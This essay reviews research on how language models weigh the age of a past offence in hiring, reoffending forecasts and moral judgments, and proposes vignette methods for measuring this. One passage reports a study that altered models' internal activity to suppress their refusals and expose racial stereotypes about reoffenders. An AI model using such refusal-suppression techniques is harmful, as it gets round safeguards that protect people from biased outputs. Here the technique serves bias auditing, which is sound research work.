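A hazard of 3% describes a group and doesn't identify which three people in a hundred will be arrested. A more detailed model can divide people into smaller groups, but each estimate is still based on what happened to other people with similar records. Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Safe to Hire*, using records from seven states between 1992 and 2021. The model outperformed some existing approaches, but problems of fairness and practical use remain.

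Most of the waiting times come from people first arrested between 1980 and 1990, and criminal records have since become more common. RAND reports that 6.4% of Americans born before 1949 had been arrested by age 26, compared with 23% of those born between 1979 and 1988. If many people are now arrested who once wouldn't have been, an old arrest may predict less than it did in 1980. The similar results for the 1985 and 1990 groups are reassuring, but they don't cover someone convicted in 2015.

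Refusing people work may also slow the fall in their risk of reoffending, which would make the refusals look justified in later data. None of the waiting-time studies tested whether refusals have this effect. Blumstein and Nakamura cite research in which stable employment strongly predicts that a person will stop offending, but people who find steady work may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

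### A fixed input for time

Older forecasting software could take elapsed time directly. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to help officers decide what to do with people in custody. It forecast whether a person would commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none within two years. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, list its 34 inputs. Separate entries record the years since the last serious, violent, sexual, weapon, drug and property offence, and since the last time in custody. If there was no such event, the entry is 100 years. (A further entry, for years since any offence at all, is left empty instead.)

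The tool combined 509 decision trees, each sorting people by a series of if-then tests. Suppose one tree tested whether the last property offence was more than eight years ago. Dana, whose last one was twelve years ago, would go down the same branch as somebody who had never stolen anything and whose entry was 100. A test set at fifty years would separate them, to Dana's disadvantage, for most of her life. The training data, 104,000 custody decisions from 2008 to 2012, determined which tests the trees used.

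The tool also used the number of earlier property offences and the person's age at the first one, which don't change just because time passes. For Dana, they would stay at one and 23. Even with explicit dates, only 62.8% of the tool's forecasts on 14,882 later cases were correct, compared with about 41% for random guessing in the same proportions. Only about a third of the people it labelled high-risk committed a serious offence within two years.

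A language model has no dedicated input for the number of years that have passed, and may have to work it out from a date in a report. An employer's software could calculate this and write "eleven years since conviction" into the prompt. But the Durham tool's training used records of who reoffended to set how much its inputs counted, and general training on text does not do this for that phrase.

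### A benchmark for forecasts

Published figures give a rough half-life for the extra risk that a record carries. Among New Yorkers convicted after a first property arrest at 19 or 20 in 1980, the hazard fell to 10% after 2.9 years and to 3% after 8.2 years. The 2012 report treats 3% as two percentage points above the level for people never arrested, which puts that level at 1%. The excess fell from nine points to two in a little over five years. If it fell by the same proportion each year, it halved about every 2.4 years. The same calculation for violent offences gives about 3.5 years. Both values are approximate because each is based on two data points from the cautious end of the margin of error.

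When an employer asks a language model how likely Dana is to offend again, the model's answers should have roughly this shape, with most of the drop in the first decade and very little excess risk left by the twelfth year. A model that treated her theft as nearly as strong a sign of risk in 2026 as in 2016 would be forecasting poorly. The data can't show whether a model is wrong about how much blame she deserves or whether her former employer should forgive her, and neither a retributivist nor Clarke would have to change position because of a hazard rate.

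## Measuring how a model discounts an offence by its age

Reoffending data show roughly how a forecast should fall with time. To check a language model against them, a researcher first has to measure the model's own discount curve. The standard tool is a vignette experiment, which repeats a short description with one detail changed, in this case the age of one offence. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) applies the same idea to a model trained on court cases. The researchers changed only one value in a case, such as the defendant's age, and recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved. Changing the number of earlier cases moved them most, by 0.32 percentage points on average.

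### From a vignette to a curve

The researcher writes a vignette with one blank for the offence's age, such as "The applicant stole money from an employer ___ years ago. A court convicted her within months, and she repaid the money. She is now applying for a job as a bookkeeper." The researcher then fills the blank with different numbers and changes nothing else.

The model can then be asked for a judgment of severity ("How much should the theft count against her, from 0 to 10?"), a forecast ("How likely is she to steal again?") or a decision ("Should the firm interview her?"). Each question needs its own curve, because a model can answer one harshly and another leniently. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations read about patients who had engaged in harmful behaviour. They rated the patients' responsibility at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost exactly the human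 average of 4.42, but resisted denying them care on that basis.

The elapsed times should include some on either side of seven and ten years, where American rules often set a limit. They should also include some of thirty years or more, because only very old offences show the floor, which is the weight an offence keeps however old it gets.

Each version also needs several wordings, and the model should answer each wording several times. Roy and colleagues sent every résumé to each of their four models 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. They repeated the calls even though they had set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, because answers can still vary from one call to the next. For Dana's theft, eight elapsed times, ten wordings and 20 calls would produce 1,600 answers from one model. These answers are not independent observations, because repeating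 a wording makes the result more precise for that wording only. The margin of error should therefore depend mainly on how much the results differ between the ten wordings.

Finally, the researcher fits a function to the average ratings by choosing the values that bring the curve as close to them as possible.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and step curves

An exponential curve removes the same proportion of what is left in every equal period:

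J(t) = F + (J0 − F) · 2^(−t/h)

J(t) is the severity at elapsed time t, J0 is the severity of a fresh offence, F is the floor and h is the half-life. In an invented example, J0 = 8, F = 2 and h = 5 years. The part of the severity that fades with time is 8 − 2 = 6. Ten years is two half-lives, so this part halves to 3 and then to 1.5, and J(10) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. After twelve years and nine months, as in Dana's case, the severity would be about 3.0.

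A hyperbolic curve has the same three quantities in a different arrangement:

J(t) = F + (J0 − F) / (1 + t/h)

Like an exponential curve with half-life h, a hyperbolic curve removes half of the weight that age can remove from an offence by time h, but it removes more than the exponential curve before that point and less after it. With a half-life of five years, the exponential curve removes three quarters by the tenth year and the hyperbolic curve by the fifteenth.

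A step stays at J0 until a set time and then drops straight to F. A model that had learned a seven-year rule from its training text might produce this shape. The table compares the three shapes using the invented values above, with the step at seven years.

| Elapsed time | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 years | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
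| 20 years | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 30 years | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

*The Other Mind* (2025) gives some reason to expect a hyperbolic curve from a language model. It asked 12 models how similar one year was to another. The larger models tended to compress the past roughly logarithmically around a reference year, treating two distant years as more similar than two recent years equally far apart. If severity fell exponentially with this compressed time, it would fall hyperbolically with calendar time, since e^(−ln(1 + t/h)) = 1/(1 + t/h). But the models were comparing years, not judging offenders, so this only justifies including the hyperbolic curve among the candidates.

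Researchers who test too few elapsed times cannot tell which curve is right. Suppose a model rates the theft at 8 when it is fresh, 5 after five years and 4 after ten. A hyperbolic curve with a floor of 2 and a half-life of five years passes through all three points, and so does an exponential curve with a floor of 3.5 and a half-life of about 3.2 years. The curves imply different amounts of permanent severity. A rating at thirty years would help to decide between them, because the hyperbolic curve predicts 2.9 and the exponential curve predicts 3.5.

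Averaging ratings across wordings can also hide the shape of the discount. If the rating drops suddenly at five years under one wording, at seven under another and at ten under a third, the average falls in steps that look like a gradual discount, even though no wording produced one. It is therefore better to fit each wording and each model separately before combining the results.

### Tests of consistency

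A discount curve doesn't show whether a model discounts at the right speed, but it can show whether the model is consistent.

Severity should not rise as an offence gets older if nothing else has changed. Small rises will occur by chance, so a rise matters only if it persists across different wordings. The vignette should also fix when the conviction and the repayment happened, since both affect how to interpret a rise. Kakkar and Affinito, in *Why Delays in Delivering Justice Lead to Harsher Sentencing*, argue that people punish more harshly when justice is slow, but that delay comes before the sentence, and most of Dana's twelve years came after her conviction. Douglas's argument about people who never make amends could justify a rise for an offender who kept the money.

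Different wordings of the same facts should give similar curves, but evidence from hiring suggests that with many models they often would not. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao wrote profiles of 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations and presented each in five forms, such as bullet points, paragraphs and more polished prose. An automatic check removed any version that changed the evidence. Models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Rewriting reversed between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons, depending on the model. The models were small, and some pairs had equal qualifications, so a tiny change in score could alter the result. A change in wording could just as easily alter the decision about Dana if her rating were close to a cut-off.

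Models' answers may also be less stable for older offences. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered accounts of everyday conflicts and recorded how often the models' verdicts changed. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. If an old theft similarly leaves a model between blame and no blame, older offences will need to be tested with more wordings than recent ones.

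The curve should also be the same for different people who committed the same offence. Political opponents make a good test, because a model told to play a conservative or a progressive might excuse its own side sooner. Wu measured political fit between simulated jurors and defendants by multiplying a number for the juror's ideology by one for the defendant's affinity, so that a match gave a positive result. Wu then estimated how much this fit and the defendant's emotion and remorse each changed the verdict's severity. To test discounting, a researcher would add terms for elapsed time and for the product of time and fit.

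An audit without that product could miss the bias. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model rates a fresh bribery offence at 8 for politicians of both parties, with a floor of 2. The half-life is five years for the favoured party and ten for the other party. Ratings of fresh offences show no bias, but after ten years the rating is 3.5 for a politician of the favoured party and 5 for one of the other party.

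Removing the name from a vignette doesn't guarantee that the model treats the person as anonymous. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), also by Chen and Xiao, nine models often identified the cultural background that an invented applicant's résumé was meant to suggest from activities, interests and community involvement alone. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the clues were faint. A test of equal treatment should therefore include both kinds of clue, because with obvious clues alone the models may all seem equally able to infer a person's background.

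Different offences can have different curves if something explains the difference. Violent offences predict new arrests for longer than property offences do, so a slower decline is reasonable when the question is about risk. When the question is about blame, harm may explain the difference. *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* found that people discounted very harmful acts, such as sexual assault, less than other acts. If a model's judgments softened faster for assault than for shoplifting, that would need an explanation. The researcher should write down the expected order before seeing the results, because any order is easy to explain afterwards.

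### What else changes with the date

A person's age now equals her age at the offence plus the elapsed time, so changing the elapsed time always changes at least one of the two ages. If Dana is always 36 now, she was 35 at a theft one year ago and 18 at a theft eighteen years ago, and a model may judge the older theft less harshly because she was young. If she is always 23 at the theft, she is 24 after one year and 53 after thirty, and the model may respond to her present age instead. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, changing only the defendant's age moved the predictions by an average of 0.17 percentage points, about half as much as changing the number of earlier cases. Leaving both ages out doesn't remove the problem, because the model may assume ages. The best available design is to run the test once with present age fixed and once with age at the offence fixed, then check whether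 the curves agree. If they differ, the researcher can report the range but cannot attribute the difference to elapsed time alone.

An older offence also leaves more later conduct to consider. A vignette that says a theft happened twelve years ago and mentions nothing since may imply twelve honest years. Adding "she has had no further arrests" makes that assumption explicit, but twelve years without an arrest are still stronger evidence of reform than one year. This is a problem only when measuring the effect of time alone. Fenwick and colleagues argue that any reduction in an old record's weight should still allow later conduct to change the assessment.

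The coma case can separate time from conduct. In one version of the vignette, Dana would be unconscious from the day after the theft until shortly before the judgment. In another, she would work honestly throughout. Good conduct could not explain a fall in severity in the first version, and the difference between the two versions would show how much the honest years added. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* suggests that this difference might be larger for some questions than for others. Patients who had stopped their harmful behaviour were still judged responsible for it, but the judgment that they deserved to lose care became milder.

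Social norms may change between the offence and the judgment. A model could treat an insulting post from 1998 more leniently than one from 2024 because the post is older, or because more people accepted such language in 1998. *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* found that people's beliefs about what someone in the past could have known helped explain how much they blamed that person. Theft from an employer is a useful comparison, since people disapproved of it just as clearly in 1998. If the model's severity fell much faster with age for the post than for the theft, changing norms would be a likely reason.

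A researcher might instead keep the offence in 2014 and change the stated date of the judgment. This holds constant the norms at the time of the offence, but the norms at the time of judgment still vary. Asking the model to correct for changing norms would be risky, because *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that language models represent changes in national cultures unreliably.

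How the vignette expresses time also matters. "Twelve years ago" gives the elapsed time directly, while "in 2014" requires the model to subtract 2014 from whatever year it treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models when recurring events had last happened and inferred the current year from each answer. Across 18 facts, no model's answers implied a consistent year. A vignette with "in 2014" should therefore also state today's date. If the two phrasings still give different curves, the model is probably responding to the form of the date as well as to the elapsed time.

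Dates can influence judgments that have nothing to do with wrongdoing. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models compared two answers to the same task, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. On one set of material, swapping the labels changed 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts to favour the answer with the newer label, but only 4% of Gemini's. A general preference for recent dates might partly offset a discount for old offences, or affect how a model reads the rest of an old record. To check, the researcher could attach the same range of dates to something harmless in the vignette, such as Dana's bookkeeping certificate. If the ratings still changed, the date itself would be affecting them.

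### How the format can create an effect

A researcher could show a model two applicants, one who stole three years ago and one who stole twelve years ago, and ask which is the better candidate, but *Beyond the Name* shows how this kind of comparison can go wrong. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 versions of 20 base résumés and made 41,717 paired comparisons. The model had to choose one candidate in some comparisons and could declare a tie in others.

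When the models had to choose between two résumés, their choices mostly reflected which one came first. They also tended to prefer résumés with an extra block of text, even when it contained no clues about culture. The selection-rate ratio (how often the models chose one group divided by how often they chose the comparison group) was 0.39, which seemed to show severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When they scored résumés separately, any difference common to the minority candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

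A comparison between old and recent thefts could fail in the same way. If a model barely distinguished them, a forced choice could still turn a difference of a tenth of a point into a preference for the older theft in every pair. The researcher could conclude that the model discounts heavily when it hardly discounts at all. Separate scores avoid this problem because they measure the size of the difference. Where a comparison is necessary, both orders should appear equally often, and ties should be possible. (A tie may still conceal a small preference, so it doesn't prove that the model treats the candidates identically.)

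An application that mentions a conviction is longer than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The application without the conviction should include a harmless sentence of similar length, or the measured effect of the conviction will also reflect the models' tendency to favour longer résumés.

Yes-or-no questions can also distort the result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models' answers changed when a question was reworded, with its logic intact, so that "no" rather than "yes" favoured an action. People's answers were relatively stable. The models also tended to favour doing nothing. For Dana, half of the prompts should therefore ask whether to interview her and half whether to reject her. If a model answers "no" to both, its answers contradict each other and neither shows how much the theft matters.

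A yes-or-no answer may also be too coarse to show any discount. Most models in *Beyond the Name* shortlisted every candidate, which would produce a flat line whatever the age of a theft. A numerical scale can also hide detail if its range is too narrow. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) had a model rate how similar events were to the present. When the researchers widened the scale to run from −1 to 1, the ratings showed a gradual decline for events up to fifty years old and a sharp fall for future ones, which the narrower scale had hidden. If Dana's researcher offered only the whole numbers from 1 to 3, a theft could never score below 1, and the lowest permitted answer would look like the model's own limit on how far it discounts the theft.

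### Experiments that vary elapsed time

No published experiment appears to have presented a language model with the same admitted offence, varied how long ago it happened, and measured how severely the model judged the offender. Studies of criminal records, such as *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tend to keep the date fixed or leave it out. There also appears to be no controlled test of an old social media post or scandal.

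The closest experiment is in *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappala and colleagues, 2025), which varied whether an alleged victim reported a crime 5, 20 or 35 years later. GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each given an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial. The researchers also varied the defendant's race, his job (landscaper or dentist) and whether one or five people accused him, which made 24 versions. Each model judged every version 32 times, giving a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict each time, for a total of 2,304 responses.

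Longer delays slightly lowered the probability of guilt. The delay accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 35% for the number of accusers. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.60 times as high after five years as after 35 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.05). At that ratio, if 18% of defendants were convicted after 35 years, 26% would be convicted after five.

The odds after 20 years were 1.26 times those after 35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The article gives a p-value of .700, but its coefficient and standard error imply about .07, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The corrected value would still be slightly above the usual significance threshold of .05.

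Of the three models, o1-preview showed the strongest effect and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the weakest, with probabilities that hardly varied between versions. The delay had also made little difference in the human experiment that Sun and colleagues copied, which was published in 2023. The models are now about two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts at once and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. GPT-4o and o1-preview chose the one with the shorter delay every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely refused to choose. The separate ratings show that delay had a small effect, though these comparisons alone might make it seem decisive. Chen and Xiao found the same problem in hiring.

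The estimated odds fall by the same proportion from 5 to 20 years as from 20 to 35. If the decline is exponential with no floor, the odds halve about every 44 years, with a confidence interval of roughly 29 to 93 years. Three delays are too few to show whether the curve has a floor. The calculation doesn't measure how quickly models forgive, because the defendant denied the charge and the models were judging whether he did it.

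The models' answers about memory support this reading. Before giving a verdict, each model rated how strong the accuser's memory was likely to be. The models gave lower ratings after longer delays, and these ratings helped to explain the lower probabilities of guilt. Asking about memory just before the verdict may have exaggerated its importance, but a pilot study without those questions also found more guilty verdicts after shorter delays, so the questions did not create the effect. None of this applies to Dana, because a court convicted her and nobody's memory of the theft is in dispute.

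*Good/Evil Reputation Judgment of Celebrities by LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Tsuchida, Yokoyama and Utsuro, 2025) comes closer to testing how a model judges known wrongdoing, but the test was not controlled. The researchers asked GPT-4o to classify 22 celebrities, some of whom had been involved in scandals between 2001 and 2024. The labels were "illegal", "legal but unethical", "legal and ethical but unpopular and criticized" and "not particularly evil". The model agreed with the researchers' labels for 14 of the 22 celebrities without extra information, and for 21 when given text from web pages.

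All eight of the original errors concerned scandals after October 2023, when the model's training data ended. The model rated each of those celebrities "not particularly evil", presumably because it had no information about what had happened. On a graph, older scandals would seem to receive harsher judgments than the newest ones because of this knowledge cutoff. Supplying the missing facts removed most of the pattern. A researcher measuring a discount curve should therefore invent the people and put every relevant fact in the prompt.

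Even with web pages, this test could not have revealed a discount. A theft from 2001 was just as illegal as one from 2023, so the correct label doesn't depend on the year. The celebrities also did different things and had different careers afterwards. To measure a discount, researchers would need to ask the model how much each act should count against the person today, changing the year but not the person or the act.

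Some evaluations fix in advance how much elapsed time matters. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models update their judgments as evidence arrives, rates the moral importance of story details from 1 to 5 and gives "This was a couple of years ago" as an example of a 1. That rating may be reasonable for a quarrel between flatmates, but nobody has yet measured how much elapsed time matters for a theft.

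## What studies show about models judging people with criminal records

Several studies have tested how language models treat people with criminal records, but they mostly gave the models a label or a count of convictions, without dates. An early example, *SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023), tests models' responses to stigmas, which are characteristics that lower other people's opinion of someone. It combines a list of 93 stigmas in American life, ranging from facial scars to gang membership, with 37 everyday situations that could involve any of them. In one situation, a user who has interviewed a job candidate mentions the stigma and asks "Should I hire them?" In another, a landlord asks whether to renew a tenant's lease. Each situation has a plain version, one that encourages a favourable answer (the candidate is "a perfect fit") and one that expresses doubt. With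 37 control questions that mention no stigma, the test has 10,360 questions.

The researchers considered "can't tell" the right answer to the plain version because it contained so little information. They counted an answer as biased if it went against the person with the stigma. Two open models of the time, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gave biased answers to 45–59% of the questions, depending on the settings. "Sex offender" and "drug dealing" were among the stigmas that drew the most bias. Stigmas that referred directly to race or gender drew less, so an audit limited to race and gender could miss much of the bias against people with records.

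Part of the result may come from a tendency to answer "no". When "no" was the biased answer, as with the lease, Flan-T5 answered "no" 69% of the time. When "yes" was the biased answer, as when a doctor asked whether to refuse a patient, it answered "no" 88% of the time, and so appeared almost unbiased. Asking the model to reason step by step brought the two rates of biased answers much closer, to 54% and 42%. With a model like this, whether a tenant with a drug conviction keeps her home might depend on how the landlord phrases the question.

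The scoring also cannot separate prejudice from a relevant concern, because the hiring question doesn't name the job, and a sex offence matters more for a job at a school than for one at a warehouse. The researchers didn't vary how long ago the offence happened, so "sex offender" could describe someone convicted last month or forty years ago.

Later stigma benchmarks moved away from fixed questions. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SDARE-BENCH* that such questions have become less informative because newer models suppress openly harmful answers. They also used a list of 93 stigmas, but placed them in 1,138 messages from single users and 1,388 conversations among four people, and let the models reply freely. They removed any item flagged by any of five content filters, so the remaining prejudice was mostly polite or indirect.

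The eight models expressed stigma more often when replying to groups than to single users. When one speaker stigmatised somebody and the other three joined in, an average of 97.5% of the replies expressed stigma, according to a classifier the researchers trained on human ratings. That figure combines many kinds of stigma, so it doesn't measure how models treat people with records. The researchers varied who was speaking and how they expressed the stigma, but not how old an offence was. Still, a hiring panel discussing Dana in a group chat with an AI assistant would be closer to these conversations than to a single question about whether to hire her.

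### Forecasts from undated records

A forecast of reoffending is easier to check than an answer about whether to hire someone, because researchers can compare it with what happened. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's age, gender, current charge, number of prior convictions and juvenile charges. The models predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The paper compares their predictions with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American criminal justice, and with the majority vote of 20 online workers per defendant.

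About 48% of the defendants were arrested again. The workers and COMPAS predicted reoffending at close to that rate, while all three language models overpredicted it. The models were no more accurate than the workers. They agreed with the workers 83% to 87% of the time, but with COMPAS only 60% to 67% of the time. One explanation is that the models had learned what people tend to believe about offenders rather than who reoffends. Another is that the models and the workers were given the same short descriptions, whereas COMPAS was not.

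Details unrelated to the defendant's past could change the forecasts. Attaching a photo changed the answers of the two models that accepted images, and a blank placeholder had much the same effect as a face. Telling Llama to ignore race and other protected characteristics sharply reduced the number of people it predicted would reoffend, and usually made it less accurate. Adding the COMPAS score to the prompt made all three models more accurate.

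The descriptions gave the number of prior convictions but not their dates, so a 45-year-old man with two convictions from his teens would look the same as one with two from the past year. In one published answer, about a defendant with six prior convictions, GPT-4o wrote that it lacked information about any rehabilitation or change in circumstances since those convictions, but it still answered "yes". The study doesn't show whether the model would have used that information.

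*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared people facing drug charges in Washington. The researchers first asked about one defendant at a time, and the model predicted that nobody would reoffend. (They started with a Qwen model and later switched to GPT-4o-mini, and the paper does not make clear which one gave these answers.) They then asked GPT-4o-mini which of two defendants was more likely to be arrested again within four years.

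In the comparisons, the model's scores closely followed prior felony convictions, and its one-sentence explanations also tended to put past arrests and convictions first. The scores correlated only weakly with age (0.28). Older defendants tended to receive higher risk scores, although in the data they were less likely to be arrested again once other facts were taken into account. This may be because older people have had more time to acquire convictions. The prompts gave no timing for a conviction beyond "in the past".

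The near-zero correlation between these scores and actual rearrest means that GPT-4o-mini added nothing to a forecast based on the recorded facts. The researchers had first used a statistical model to sort defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, and GPT-4o-mini compared people only within a group. The correlation therefore doesn't measure whether GPT-4o-mini could tell a high-risk group from a low-risk one.

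These two studies used different defendants and prompts, so their results are not directly comparable. Mallari's team also ended the prompt with the start of an answer that pushed the model to choose "yes" or "no". Even so, the models predicted too many new offences in one study and none in the other, which is a reason not to read much into a single yes-or-no forecast.

### Stereotypes about reformed prisoners

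*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that is less closely related to forgiveness than the phrase "prisoner reform" in its name suggests. The researchers asked ten open models which of ten groups was most likely to fit a description, such as "a released prisoner who will never commit a crime again" or its counterpart, a released prisoner who would reoffend. The groups came from 16 categories, including race, religion and nationality, and the researchers worded each question in ten ways.

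Models often refuse such questions. To find out what the refusals concealed, Himelstein and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to make refusals less likely. One Qwen model then named a group in 94% of questions, up from 13%. In a published example, Llama-3.1-8B chose "Black" as the race of the likely reoffender 460% more often than an even split among ten groups would produce, which works out to 56% of its answers instead of 10%.

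This is evidence of a stereotype linking race with reoffending. It doesn't show how the model would treat a particular Black applicant who had served a sentence, because the question included no individual, offence, later conduct or dates. The model also had to pick one group, so a weak association could produce a large imbalance in its answers.

The paired descriptions are still useful, as long as researchers read the two results together. If a model named the same group for both the reformed prisoner and the reoffender, it might simply associate that group with prison. If it named one group for reform and another for reoffending, it would have a stereotype about who can change. Such a model might give less weight to ten law-abiding years from an applicant in the group it associates with reoffending, though Himelstein and colleagues did not test this.

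### Blame without consequences

A model can judge someone responsible for past conduct without letting that conduct affect its decision. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tested this with a scenario in which two patients needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked, but had since stopped. The models could give the kidney to either patient or leave the choice to chance. The scenario equalised the medical effects of the behaviour, so the only difference was B's past.

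In the earlier human study that supplied the cases, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to Patient A and 3.2% gave it to Patient B. Most of the 19 model configurations nearly always chose at random. Models that reasoned before answering chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the others. The models also rated a decision based on B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

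The researchers looked at written reasoning from cases where a model rated B's responsibility as high but opted for a random choice. In most of this reasoning, the model acknowledged that B was responsible, then set this aside for the sake of equal treatment. Turning on extended reasoning raised responsibility ratings in five of seven model families but did not make the models more willing to act on them. Exceptions included Llama-4-Scout, which almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose Patient B about a fifth of the time.

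Dana's case differs from the kidney story in ways that could matter. Smoking is not a crime and has no obvious victim, and an employer is unlikely to choose a bookkeeper by lottery. Most importantly, a past theft may help predict future behavior, whereas the kidney story removed any medical reason to prefer one patient. A version about hip replacement restored such a reason, because smoking can complicate recovery from surgery. On average, models chose Patient A in 23% of hip cases, compared with 16% of kidney cases and 12% of lung cancer cases. The difference was not statistically significant across models, but it was large for a few. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku always chose at random in the kidney and lung cases but chose Patient A in 85% of the hip cases. So a model that refuses to punish Dana for her theft might still reject her because it considers her a risk.

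The wording of the question about blame also affects models' answers. Models were much less willing than people to say that Patient B was at "fault" for not receiving the kidney, even when the models rated B as responsible for the behaviour. They also blamed B much less when B could not have known about the health risk, while people's answers hardly changed. Reducing blame for this reason is excusing B rather than forgiving B, so it wouldn't help Dana, who knew she was stealing.

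The study did not vary how long ago the harmful behaviour had stopped, and none of the patients had a criminal record. Its main lesson for research on old offences is that blame and consequences need separate scores. For example, a researcher might ask a model how much Dana is to blame for a theft and whether to interview her, then repeat both questions while varying how long ago the theft happened. Each answer could change with time or stay the same, which gives four possible patterns, and one score alone could not distinguish all four.

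| Blame as the theft gets older | Effect on the interview decision | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Shrinks | A pattern that resembles forgiveness |
| Shrinks | Shrinks | Blame itself fades, as Khoury and Matheson argue it can |
| Stays high | None at any age | A rule of equal treatment, which leaves time nothing to discount |
| Shrinks | Stays the same | A fixed rule, such as an employer's ban on anyone with a history of dishonesty |

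Most models in the kidney study behaved as in the third row, at least for patients who had already stopped. Their decisions might look forgiving even if their reason was equal treatment. If a model's reason is equal treatment, it should treat a patient who quit yesterday the same as one who quit twenty years ago. A test with several elapsed times could check this.

The theft might matter less to the decision only because the model predicts that Dana is now less likely to steal again. A forecast of reoffending would help show whether the first row resembles forgiveness.

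### Hiring audits and biases that reverse

Hiring audits are another reason not to generalise from one model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen models on pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Each model decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment found a 1.6-point gap in the same direction among human employers.

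Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. OpenAI's models at first favoured White-associated names, but GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-associated names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The results for gender shifted similarly, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and most of the later models favouring women.

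Only one of the models dates from 2023, which weakens the claim about generations. Release date is also not the only factor. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap, in July 2024, and a larger Llama model from that November had no significant racial gap.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on Trial* that a model's release date had no significant effect on its fairness. They had 16 models act as judges in Chinese criminal cases and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. The two findings are compatible because a bias can change direction without getting smaller. The studies also used very different tasks, choosing applicants for American jobs in one and deciding prison terms in the other.

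Hu and colleagues classify the date of the crime as an extra-legal factor, one outside the legal grounds for a sentence. If a model gave a shorter sentence because a crime was older, their measure of consistency could count this against the model, although many people would consider the shorter sentence fair. A benchmark that treats every effect of the date as an error does not distinguish reasonable reductions from arbitrary ones.

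The fourteen-model audit included no criminal records, so its results may not apply to applicants like Dana. A bias may appear only when an applicant has a record. In an invented example, a model selects 60% of applicants without a record for interviews, whatever their names. When the same résumés mention an old theft, it selects 50% of applicants with White-associated names and 35% of those with Black-associated names. Mentioning the theft lowers the rate by 10 points for the first group and 25 for the second, but an audit that varied only the names on résumés without a record would find no bias.

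To detect this, an audit needs at least four versions of each application, covering two kinds of name, each with and without a conviction. Varying the date of the conviction would show whether the gap closes as the offence gets older. The same design would work for a tenant with an old eviction or a borrower with an old bankruptcy. Existing questions about housing and loans do not always test this. Himelstein and colleagues, for example, asked which group fitted descriptions such as "likely to repay a loan", not how a lender should treat someone who had once failed to repay.

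## How models mistake the age of an offence

An audit that varies the date of a conviction relies on the model correctly calculating how old the conviction is. The calculation requires the date of the offence and today's date, and the model can get either one wrong. It can also subtract incorrectly, or get the age right and then apply an outdated fact or law.

### Two versions of the current year

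A language model has no clock, so unless the prompt or a connected tool gives the date, it can only infer the date from its training data, which contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by a team at Stanford University (August 2026), uses two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present.

A model's associative year is the first year for which it gives present and future verb forms a higher probability than past ones. To find it, the researchers gave each model sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" for a long run of years, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". Across 13 models trained only to predict text, the associative year was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data.

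Models learn the associative year from ordinary writing, in which sentences about 2015 mostly use "was" and sentences about a coming year often use "will". In OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 when the developers switched to a second collection of text. Simple counts of years and verb tenses in the two collections shifted in the same direction. Later training barely changed the associative year.

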